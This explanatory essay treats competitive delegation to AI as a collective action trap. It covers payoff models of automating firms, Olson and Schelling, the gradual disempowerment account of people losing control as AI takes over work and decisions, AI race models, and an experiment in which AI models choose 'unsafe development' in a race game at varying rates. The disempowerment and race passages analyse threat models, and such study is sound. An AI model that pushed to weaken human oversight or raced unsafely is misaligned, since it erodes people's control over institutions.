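# Competitive delegation to AI as a collective action trap: why asking one actor to hold back fails, and what can work instead

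## What is a collective action trap, and how does delegating to AI create one?

In a collective action trap, each actor makes the choice that is best for itself, but all of them like the result less than one they could reach together. For example, each fishing crew does best by catching all it can, but when every crew does this, there are soon few fish left for anyone. Social scientists have studied such traps since at least the 1960s. More recently, writers on AI have used the idea to explain why firms and governments might hand work and decisions to machines even when the people in charge would rather not.

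Two hypothetical translation agencies share a market of 100 contracts a year. Each charges $10,000 per contract and pays its translators $4,000 for the work, so each handles 50 contracts and earns $300,000. The owner of Agency A wants to keep using her translators because she trusts them and thinks a person should decide how a dosage instruction reads. Then Agency B switches to an AI system, which cuts its cost per contract to $2,000, and lowers its price to $7,000. B now gets 80 of the 100 contracts, and A's profit drops to $120,000. If A matches the new price and keeps its translators, it wins back half the market but earns only $150,000. If it automates too, it earns $250,000, so A also switches to AI.

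B had no reason to undercut before the AI system lowered its costs. If it had charged $7,000 with human translators, it would have made $3,000 on each of 80 contracts, or $240,000, less than it was already earning.

The 30% comes from a similar calculation by a Japanese freelance translator in *AIを使って安く大量に訳す。それが翻訳者の生き残る道なのでしょうか？* ("Translating cheaply and in bulk with AI: is that how translators will survive?", 2026), on the blog 翻訳個人事業主の仕事. In this example, which is also hypothetical, someone who goes from 2,500 to 5,000 words a day can charge 30% less per word and still take in more money, provided there is enough work to fill the day. But other translators, agencies and clients can use the same tools, and once they do, the speed is no longer an advantage. Law360's *As Law Firms Race To Adopt AI, Cost Concerns Grow* describes similar pressure on law firm leaders, who increasingly feel they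 must take up AI or "watch competitors swim away".

AI delegation means giving AI systems tasks or decisions that people used to handle. Delegation varies in degree, so an agency with one reviewer for every ten AI agents has delegated less than an agency with one for every hundred. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies management theory's idea of a span of control, the limit on how much one manager can direct, to the number of AI agents a human expert can reliably oversee without tiring or letting errors through. Competitive delegation means starting or increasing AI delegation because rivals do, as Agency A did. A single-actor remedy is a recommendation that one firm or state hold back whatever its rivals do, such as "A should keep its translators."

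### The payoffs

The agencies' position fits in a small table. Profits are in thousands of dollars a year, with A's first.

| | B keeps people | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people** | 300, 300 | 120, 400 |
| **A automates** | 400, 120 | 250, 250 |

If B keeps its people, A earns 300 by doing the same and 400 by automating. If B automates, A earns 120 by keeping its people and 250 by automating. Automating is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning its best choice whatever the others do. The same is true for B, so both automate and earn 250 each, when they could have earned 300 each by keeping their people. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which not cooperating is dominant for each player even though all would be better off if they all cooperated.

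The trouble comes from an externality, a cost or benefit of an actor's choice that falls on others. By automating, A gains $100,000 a year if B keeps its translators and $130,000 if B automates. B loses $180,000 in the first case and $150,000 in the second, and A bears none of that loss. Anyone who asks A to keep its translators is asking it to give up at least $100,000 a year. A request or rule is incentive-compatible if the actor concerned does best by following it, and this request is not. A charge of $150,000 a year on every agency that automates would be incentive-compatible. If B kept its translators, A would then get $250,000 by automating and $300,000 by keeping its own. If B automated, A would get $100,000 by automating and $120,000 by keeping them.

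### Olson's firms and Schelling's hockey players

The economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that, contrary to a common assumption, self-interest discourages members of a large group from acting on an interest they share. One of his examples is an industry of many small firms that all sell the same product. Every firm wants a higher price, and the price would be higher if they all produced less. But a firm that cut its output alone "would lose more than ever", because the price would fall just as far and it would have less to sell. The owner of Agency A is in a similar position.

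Olson used the state as his test case. Governments can appeal to patriotism, ideology and a shared culture, yet no major state in modern history has supported itself through voluntary contributions. Taxes are compulsory because everyone benefits from defence and public order, whether or not they pay. Someone who benefits from others' restraint or effort without doing their share is a free rider. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a person who keeps polluting the air while others take the trouble to keep it clean, and adds that this is why there are laws against pollution. Olson concluded that a large group gets what all its members want only if something compels them to contribute or rewards each of them separately for doing so. Asking the government for a rule is also difficult, because lobbying takes time and money, and firms that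 don't lobby benefit just as much.

Olson made an exception for small groups, where some members may act voluntarily. They usually do less than would be best for the group, and the larger members tend to do more than their share. Only a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, compete with one another, while very many firms are deciding how far to use those models. Olson's pessimism therefore applies more squarely to the firms using the models than to the developers.

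Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, described how *Newsweek* asked why hockey players still went without helmets after a stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. The magazine found vanity, fear of ridicule and a belief that helmets put a player at a disadvantage. One player admitted that this was foolish and said that if the league required helmets, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind". A teammate of Green's announced that he would start wearing one whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that local television viewers knew he did not. The paper reports no vote, but according to a column in the Taipei Times (2005) on Schelling's later work, players who skate bareheaded almost always favour a helmet rule in secret ballots. EconPort, a teaching site, presents the problem as a game between two teams, in which going bareheaded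 improves a team's odds of winning. When both teams do it, neither gains an advantage, but their players still suffer the injuries.

Schelling also asked how many players must hold back before they end up better off than if nobody had. He called this number *k*. With two agencies, *k* is two. In a larger group, *k* may be well below the total, so a coalition of that size can benefit from holding back, though the free riders outside it benefit more. A group may also be unable to reach *k*. Schelling observed that if enough whaling crews hunt without limit, no number of restrained crews can make themselves better off.

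Outsiders should not want competitors to escape every collective action trap. Olson's firms would profit from forming a cartel, but their customers would pay more. When both translation agencies automate, they lose $100,000 between them, while their clients save $300,000 and the translators lose some or all of the $400,000 they used to share. Schelling remarked that organising a disciplined choice is the players' problem, "not necessarily ours", since the players may be conspirators setting up a monopoly. The case for helping competing firms hold back from AI delegation therefore has to rest on how delegation affects people other than the firms.

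The hockey player said he went without a helmet because the other players did. Taken at his word, he would gladly wear one if the others did, so his situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, he would go without a helmet even if his opponents wore them, because doing so would give him an advantage.

The agencies can be in it too. Suppose that an agency which automates alone pays out $120,000 a year in refunds, because clients can compare its mistakes with a rival's human work. Once both agencies automate, clients have nothing better to compare with and the refunds stop. Two payoffs change, from 400 to 280:

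| | B keeps people | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people** | 300, 300 | 120, 280 |
| **A automates** | 280, 120 | 250, 250 |

Now A does best by keeping its people if it expects B to do so, and by automating if it expects B to automate. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if it is sure the others will. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise from B is useless because A does best by automating even if it believes the promise. The agencies therefore need an enforceable contract, a rule or a change in the payoffs. In the assurance game, as Schelling pointed out, communication may be enough, because no player has a reason to defect once each expects the others to cooperate.

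Some definitions of a trap exclude the assurance game. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, Dasdan (2025) requires five conditions: many independent actors, harm to others, a dominant strategy, a worse joint result and difficult enforcement. Dasdan finds all five both in competition between firms and in the development of AI. An assurance game has no dominant strategy, but players who distrust one another can still get stuck in it. Which game rivals are playing depends on their actual payoffs, so it cannot be determined from theory alone.

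### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of reasoning from a single market to a whole society. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests tolerably well partly because they could not run without people. Firms needed workers, and customers with wages to spend; governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This dependence gave people a form of control less visible than voting and consumer choice. It weakens as "more competitive machine alternatives" take over work, decisions, art and even companionship. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits, for instance, has less reason to represent citizens whose labour it no longer needs. This can happen if people and institutions simply follow their local incentives. It requires neither deliberate misuse nor an AI system that abruptly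 turns on its makers, the focus of most discussion of catastrophic AI risk.

Competition drives much of the process. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment and supply chains, and they think companies that insist on strict human oversight would probably fall well behind and might become uncompetitive. Employers also have a reason to prefer AI systems because they pay taxes on human workers and must obey labour law, with few equivalents for AI. And once people expect machines to take over a task, they invest less in learning it, which leaves fewer people able to do it and makes the takeover more likely. States face a similar choice, because a country that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation may lose ground to one that gives AI systems more power. Kulveit and colleagues write that decision-makers who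 resist these pressures "will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

That claim is harsher than the payoff table supports. In the table, A's owner gives in and automates. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, even if she never gave in, it would make little difference, because clients and investors would move to B and the agency that had automated would survive.

Countries that abstain fare no better. The paper considers several mitigations: laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may do or own, progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue, and norms against overly autonomous AI. Each measure sacrifices something of value, and the greater the sacrifice, the more a firm gains by getting around it. The measures also work much less well if few adopt them. If some countries forgo the economic benefits of AI to keep their institutions answerable to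 people, the most powerful economies may be those "where the population is most disempowered". These measures would need international coordination to succeed, and even then Kulveit and colleagues expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this disempowerment.

This is all a forecast, and Kulveit and colleagues do not count firms that kept people in charge and failed. Their hedged wording also leaves room for markets where customers pay for human oversight. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse, and that it shows a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". On this view, organised resistance and open conflict could change or reverse the trend. The objection has some force against the forecast, although Kulveit and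 colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that pressure on one system spills over into the others. The objection does little to support holding back alone, because a movement that could reverse the trend would itself be a large group in Olson's sense and would succeed by getting many actors to move together.

The owner of Agency A already agrees with the advice to keep people in charge. She automated because of what Agency B did, and B would have gained by automating no matter what she did. If no one can safely stop alone, who should a recommendation be addressed to?

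## Why does it not pay one firm to automate less?

The owner of Agency A automated because a cheaper rival was taking her clients. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes how firms can automate more than is good for them even if no firm undercuts another. Workers are also customers. When a firm replaces staff with AI, it keeps everything it saves on wages, but the people it laid off have less to spend at any firm, so most of the lost sales fall on its rivals. Each firm ignores that part of the loss, so they all automate past the point where their own profits are highest.

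The idea is old. Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, recognises it as Marx's "coercive competition", in which the need to stay afloat drives each firm to make choices that damage the economy they all depend on. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), which builds on the model, traces the mechanism to research on demand from the 1980s. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas calculate how much each firm automates, how much automation would be best for all the firms together, and what it costs one firm to automate less when the others don't.

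### The rate each firm chooses and the rate that suits them all

The model has N identical firms selling in one market. Each firm starts with the same number of tasks, all performed by people, and decides what share, α, to hand to AI. The table lists the other quantities, with values from one of the paper's illustrations. The last column scales these values to a task that pays $50,000 a year.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | In dollars |
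|---|---|---|---|
| N | number of firms | 7 | |
| w | a person's wage for one task | 1 | 50,000 |
| c | cost of having AI do the task | 0.3 | 15,000 |
| s = w − c | what a firm saves on each automated task | 0.7 | 35,000 |
| λ | share of their income that workers spend on the sector's products | 0.5 | |
| η | share of lost pay that displaced workers recover, from new jobs or benefits | 0.3 | |
| ℓ = λ(1−η)w | spending the sector loses for each automated task | 0.35 | 17,500 |
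| k | how steeply integration costs rise (unrelated to Schelling's *k*) | 1 | 50,000 |

Integration costs are what a firm pays to fit AI into its work. When a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, handing over the next one costs kα. With k = 1, the first tasks cost almost nothing to hand over, and the last ones cost nearly a year's wage each.

A displaced worker in this example recovers $15,000 of a $50,000 wage, a loss of $35,000. The worker would have spent half of that, $17,500, on the sector's products. The seven firms share the sector's sales equally, so each loses $2,500 in sales, including the firm that automated the task.

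That firm saves $35,000 and loses $2,500 in sales, so it keeps automating until handing over one more task would cost $32,500. It reaches that point at 65% of its tasks:

α (each firm) = (s − ℓ/N)/k = (0.7 − 0.05)/1 = 0.65

Someone who owned all seven firms would count the whole $17,500, because every lost sale would be theirs. They would stop when integration costs reached $17,500, at 35%:

α (joint profit) = (s − ℓ)/k = (0.7 − 0.35)/1 = 0.35

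The over-automation wedge is the gap between the automation rate that competing firms choose and the rate that would maximise their joint profit. As long as both rates lie between 0 and 1, the wedge equals ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, which is 0.30 in this example. The factor 1 − 1/N is the share of the lost sales borne by rivals, which is six-sevenths with seven firms.

The formula for the single firm doesn't include its rivals' rates. When a rival automates a task, the firm loses $2,500 in sales, however much it has automated itself. This loss makes the firm poorer but doesn't change its best rate, so 65% is a dominant strategy.

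Foresight doesn't help, for the same reason. The firms in the model know they are shrinking their own market, but as with the agencies, a rival's promise to hold back would not change which choice is most profitable.

### What it costs to cut back alone

For each of its task positions, a firm's profit, measured against a market in which nobody automates, is

α(s − ℓ/N) − (k/2)α² − (ℓ/N) × (the sum of its rivals' rates).

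The first term is the saving on wages minus the firm's own share of the lost sales. The second is the total cost of integration, and the third is the damage that the rivals do. With the example's values, the formula gives these profits:

| Automation rates | One firm | Each of its six rivals |
|---|---|---|
| all seven at 0.65 | 0.01625 | 0.01625 |
| the firm at 0.35, rivals at 0.65 | −0.02875 | 0.03125 |
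| all seven at 0.35 | 0.06125 | 0.06125 |
| the firm at 0.65, rivals at 0.35 | 0.10625 | 0.04625 |

If one firm cuts back alone, its payoff per position falls from 0.01625 to −0.02875, a loss of 0.045. Each of its six rivals gains 0.015 without doing anything. If all seven cut back, each gains 0.045.

Suppose that seven firms each have 1,000 positions at $50,000, and one firm alone cuts back on automation by giving 300 of its positions back to people. It gives up $10.5 million in wage savings, avoids $7.5 million in integration costs, and recovers $750,000 in sales because the 300 workers have more to spend, so it ends up $2.25 million worse off. The workers' extra spending also brings each of the six rivals $750,000, for a total of $4.5 million, twice what the first firm loses. Firms that make this cut come out ahead only if at least five of the seven make it.

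If every other firm stops at 35% automation, a firm that defects also gains exactly 0.045. The incentive to automate is just as strong when rivals hold back as when they don't, so one firm cannot weaken it by setting an example.

Small cuts cost the firm little, because 65% is its most profitable level of automation and profit barely changes near that level. Going from 65% to 64% costs it only about $2,500 a year and brings its rivals $150,000 in total. But the cost grows with the square of the cut, so a cut of 30 points costs 900 times as much as a cut of one. A firm can therefore afford a small cut by itself, but not one large enough to close the gap.

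Workers have much more at stake than owners. When all seven firms raise automation from 35% to 65%, each firm's owners lose $2.25 million a year, and the people who hold or held its 1,000 positions lose $10.5 million. Owners would therefore gain if all seven firms automated less, even if they cared nothing for their staff.

### AI that costs nothing to fit in

If integrating AI costs a firm nothing, k is zero and the firm has no reason to stop partway. It automates everything when s is larger than ℓ/N and nothing otherwise. Whether the outcome is a prisoner's dilemma then depends on how s compares with ℓ.

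At the example's prices, using AI for a task saves $35,000 and reduces the sector's sales by $17,500. All seven firms automate completely, which also maximises their joint profit. The firms therefore face no dilemma among themselves, although their former workers are much poorer.

Now let AI cost $40,000 per task instead of $15,000, so that it saves only $10,000. The sector as a whole loses $7,500 on every automated task, but a single firm still gains, because it saves $10,000 and bears just $2,500 of the lost sales. Annual profits for a firm with 1,000 positions, in millions of dollars compared with no automation at all, are:

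| | Six rivals keep people | Six rivals automate |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps people** | 0 | −15 |
| **Firm automates** | +7.5 | −7.5 |

This has the same form as the agencies' first table. A firm does better by automating in both columns, yet all seven firms end up $7.5 million below where they started. In this version of the model, the prisoner's dilemma arises when AI is only somewhat cheaper than people. If AI is very cheap, full automation is profitable for the firms even after accounting for all the customers they lose.

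### More rivals and better AI

A monopolist bears the entire loss of sales, so N is 1, the factor 1 − 1/N is zero and the wedge disappears. With the example's other values, the wedge grows as firms enter the market:

| Number of firms | Share of lost sales that falls on rivals | Rate each firm chooses | Wedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.525 | 0.175 |
| 7 | 86% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
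| 100 | 99% | 0.697 | 0.347 |

With two firms, the wedge is already half its largest possible size, so a concentrated market offers little protection unless it is close to a monopoly. The table doesn't justify monopoly, though, because a real monopolist could raise the sector's revenue by charging more, while in the model that revenue depends only on how much people have to spend.

AI can improve by getting cheaper or by producing more per task, and only the second widens the wedge between the automation rate firms choose and the rate that would maximise their joint profit. If AI gets cheaper, s rises, and both rates rise by the same amount. If AI produces more per task than a person does, a firm that automates faster than its rivals also wins a larger share of the market. Each firm therefore automates more to gain market share, but since they all do so equally, none of them gains any. Suppose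 that customers other than the sector's own workers spend $500 million a year in the sector, and that AI produces 10% more per task than a person. Each firm then automates about 78% of its tasks instead of 65%, while the rate that maximises joint profit stays at 35%. Every firm earns about $1.6 million a year less than if none had automated.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that the extra output lowers prices, so each dollar buys more, and that a calculation in dollars of profit and pay omits this benefit. They show that firms automate too much, but they do not claim that more productive AI makes society poorer on balance.

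### How much depends on the assumptions

Setting λ at 0.5 means that workers spend half of their income on the products of their own industry, but translators buy hardly any translation. If λ were 0.01, the wedge among seven firms would shrink from 30 percentage points to 0.6, and Agency A could ignore it. The agencies' trap came from lost clients, which the basic model leaves out. The mechanism can be strong only if the "sector" is a large part of the economy, with thousands or millions of firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that a single sector understates the total damage, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. That is right, but it also means that the firms in one industry would recover little by holding back together.

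The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. *When Local Optimization Breaks Global Demand*, a blog review of the paper, objects to this, and also to the assumptions that there is a single closed sector, that firms are identical and that everyone knows in advance what AI will cost to integrate. a16z, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, argues in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* that the newly rich have to spend their money somewhere, and that this spending creates new service industries. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas extend their model to include owners' spending. If owners spent half of their profits in the sector, firms in the example would automate 61% of their tasks rather than 65%, and the wedge would shrink by an eighth. Owners' spending helps less than one might expect because it too is spread over all the firms,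 so a firm that automates still passes most of the loss to its rivals.

Prices are a more serious difficulty. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht criticizes a popular scenario in which layoffs cut spending and so lead to more layoffs, with "no natural brake". He replies that prices are the brake, because they fall when supply goes up, and people then buy more. His argument is about that scenario rather than the model, whose firms settle at a definite rate instead of spiralling. Lower prices would not restore the firms' revenue in the model, since customers get more goods for the same money. But the model leaves out savings that flow into investment and a central bank that could cut interest rates when spending drops. In an economy with both, some of the lost demand would come back, and the wedge would be smaller.

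Wages can also fall as firms lay people off and more workers compete for the remaining jobs, which reduces how much a firm saves by using AI. If the wage in the example fell to $35,000, the wedge would narrow from 30 points to 21, but the people still at work would earn 30% less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this a hollow solution, because firms stop automating altogether only once people earn little more than AI costs. In the example, that wage is about $15,800, against $15,000 for AI.

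Whether firms automate too much or too little depends on η, the share of lost pay that displaced workers recover. At η = 1, the wedge is zero. Above 1, displaced workers move to better-paid work and spend more than before. Each firm then captures only a seventh of the benefit it creates, so firms automate too little. With η at 1.2, they would stop at 71% when 80% would be best for them all. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that past technologies often led to better-paid work eventually, and that building data centres creates skilled jobs now. They still expect η to stay below 1, because workers laid off in earlier waves suffered large and lasting drops in earnings.

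Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs differ widely. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment contrasts an "excited" camp, which expects productivity gains to create large numbers of new jobs, with an "alarmed" camp, which fears that AI will take over some jobs entirely and that competition from AI-first businesses will speed up layoffs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) raises the possibility that AI will take over many tasks within jobs but not the jobs themselves. In that case, automating a task would not necessarily eliminate anyone's wage, and demand would fall by less than the formula implies. Workers' interests also differ. In the model of *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation is attractive to high-skilled workers as well as to firms.

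The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that firms choose only once. Real firms compete year after year and can respond to what the others did. Suppose each of the seven stays at 35% as long as all the others do, and moves to 65% permanently if any firm goes higher. A firm that defects earns $2.25 million more in the first year and $2.25 million less in every later year than if it had held back. Restraint is then the better choice for any firm that values next year's profit at more than half of this year's, as nearly every firm does.

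But Dasdan notes that the theorems behind the escape require patient players, a game without a last round, and actions that everyone can observe. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that a firm can see how much work its rivals have automated. They add that a firm can't recover the large costs of automating, so retaliation can punish a defector but can't undo the defection.

*The Reverse Big Push* questions whether automating is always the dominant strategy. In its model, firms choose between using AI to replace workers and using it to make them more productive. The wages they pay add to demand, which affects which choice is more profitable. When this feedback is weak, replacing workers is best for a firm whatever the others do, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's result follows as a special case. When it is strong enough, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

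### The model beside US employment data

If the mechanism is at work, mass layoffs should coincide with falling profits in the industries that automate. Ordinary models of competition would not easily explain this pattern, because in them a technology that cuts costs raises profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the pattern first in industries with many small competitors and capable AI, and suggest looking at customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. They say that displacement has not reached the scale the mechanism requires, and describe their result as a structural vulnerability, not a diagnosis of a present crisis.

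They cite, for example, a September 2025 CNBC report in which the chief executive of Salesforce, a business software company, confirmed 4,000 layoffs and said that with AI the company needed fewer people. Cuts of that size at one company are far too small to noticeably reduce consumer spending across the country.

The effect may be larger for people starting out. Using a large payroll database, three Stanford economists found that generative AI had significantly reduced job opportunities for workers aged 22 to 25. *Young Workers Haven’t Been Replaced by AI* disputes this and argues that economists are looking for these workers in the wrong places. Neither side's evidence tests the model, because its distinctive prediction is about profits. A healthy job market wouldn't refute the model either, since the wedge would be close to zero if displaced workers quickly found equally good jobs.

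The model covers only one harm, lost consumer demand. Other harms of AI delegation, such as weaker human oversight, lost skills or the loss of civic influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear, fit it only by analogy. Replacing ℓ with one of these harms gives the same formula if the harm grows steadily with each task and the firm responsible bears only a 1/N share, but nobody has measured these harms in a way that would give ℓ a value. Lost demand also hurts the firms themselves, which gives them a reason to want a rule that binds them all. When the harm falls on patients or voters instead, the firms may already be doing as well as they can, and they have no such reason.

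## Is the situation always a prisoner's dilemma?

In the layoff model, automating is a firm's best choice whatever its rivals do, and many writers describe AI development the same way. But a modest change in the payoffs can turn the same rivalry into a different game, which needs a different remedy.

In the translation agencies' prisoner's dilemma, a promise from B needs enforcement, while in their assurance game, credible information that B will hold back is enough. Now suppose that mistakes cost each agency that automates $150,000 a year in refunds, whatever the other does. Like the $150,000 charge on automation, the refunds mean that A earns more by keeping its translators whether or not B automates, so there is no trap. A can make that choice without a promise from B or a rule, as long as it estimates the refunds accurately.

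The same companies can be in different games at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how AI models choose, treats races to build more capable systems as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. It classifies scenarios but does not measure any real company's payoffs.

### A race between teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

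A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can win by skimping on safety when μ is small.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. Gain and cost balance at

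s = μ/(en).

With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 1, both choose a precaution level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If μ is at least *en*, all teams take every precaution and the danger disappears. If μ is smaller, then by the same calculation a team gains from cutting its precautions slightly even when all its rivals take every precaution, so their promises would not restrain it.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. A team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a limit of 1. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's choice depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. The runner-up can win only by setting its safety at least Δ below the leader's, and this isn't worth the risk as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if its lead is larger than *e*,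 so close races are more dangerous.

With μ = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Here hostility, extra teams and extra information all raise the danger or leave it unchanged, but only the effect of hostility holds throughout the model. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, more teams can make the race safer. At μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Public information can also be safer than private information if both μ and *e* are low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is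 67% when everyone's capability is public and 78% when each team knows only its own. The risk is still lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own.

The finding about information also depends on the teams choosing only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If each firm responds only to the two firms' current positions, the stable outcomes depend on the level of risk. At low risk, the only stable outcome is a race. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing (keeping capability in step with safety) are both stable, as in an assurance game. At high risk, only pacing is stable.

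An alarmingly high risk of disaster can still be too low to make slowing down together profitable for the firms. If the risk is constant whenever the firms are ahead of safety, two equal firms earn more by pacing together only when the annual risk exceeds the extra profit growth they get from racing. If racing adds four percentage points a year to profit growth, for example, a 3% annual chance of disaster gives the firms no reason to slow down, even together, because they count only their own lost profits.

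In this model, secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn how close the race is just before a single, final decision, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms use what they learn to catch a rival that breaks away. The effect of information therefore depends on whether a company learns how strong its rivals are or whether they are holding back. In *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, a general model that isn't about AI, Sorokin and Matros (2026) find that uncertainty lowers effort when a leader's work makes the follower's less effective, as strong patents can, and raises effort when the leader's discoveries spill over to the follower.

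### Five factors that help companies cooperate

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, ask when a company should keep up an acceptable level of investment in safety. They compare the company's expected payoffs, given how likely it thinks its rival is to do the same. In the agencies' assurance game, A gains $20,000 by holding back if B does too, and loses $130,000 if B doesn't, so A should hold back only if it is more than about 87% sure that B will (130 divided by 150). Even in an assurance game, then, a vague statement of good intentions may not be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by not holding back even if it is certain that B will.

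Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation more likely. The table gives an example of each and shows how changing one payoff by $50,000 would affect A's decision.

| Factor | Example | Change in A's payoff | Confidence A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Companies disclose enough for rivals to check their safety work | none | 87%, but easier to reach |
| Shared upside: joint restraint pays more | Customers pay extra for safe products | 300 to 350 | 65% |
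| Low exposure: restraint alone costs less | A company that comes second still keeps much of its business | 120 to 170 | 80% |
| Low advantage: exploiting a rival's restraint pays less | A regulator fines a company that cuts corners to get ahead | 280 to 230 | 65% |
| Shared downside: cutting corners together pays less | Accidents bring lawsuits against all the companies | 250 to 200 | 80% |

Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain from being first to market too, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make safety failures expensive in established industries.

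They point out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves an assurance game, but the reverse is not always true. When it is unclear which game the companies are in, it is therefore safer to choose a remedy that would solve a prisoner's dilemma, if one is available with acceptable drawbacks.

### Races with people and AI agents

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play an online race game for money. Their main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs, each playing a company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at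 the end won 100 points, worth £2. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything, and this risk rose with the share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The maximum risk determines what kind of game this is. The next table shows a player's expected points for making the same choice in every round, calculated from the paper's formulas. The 30% and 95% rows are illustrations that the experiment did not include.

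| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | Deadlock: both prefer a race |
| 30% | 59 | 85.1 | 5.4 | 47.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | Assurance game |
| 95% | 59 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 3.4 | No trap: restraint always pays |

The 90% version is still an assurance game, but barely. Trust is also more fragile than the table shows, because players could change course during the race. A player who plays unsafe once and then safe for the rest of the race beats an always-safe rival by half a step and takes very little risk.

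Participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Most choices were unsafe even where two players who had consistently chosen safe development would have had a strong reason to continue.

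The rival's previous move was a better guide to what a player would do. The odds that a player would choose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival played unsafe as after the rival played safe. Fernández Domingos and Han found this in an exploratory analysis they ran after their predictions failed. In another regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the corresponding estimate falls by more than half and narrowly misses statistical significance, so part of the pattern may come from pairs that tended to play unsafe throughout. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just played safe, being ahead made a player less likely to play unsafe, but the effect is significant only when the analysis accounts for first-round choices.

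In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same race. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. A company that hands such decisions to an AI agent might therefore race or hold back depending on which model it bought. In races with three to five players, adding rivals had no consistent effect, whereas it did in most of Armstrong and colleagues' results.

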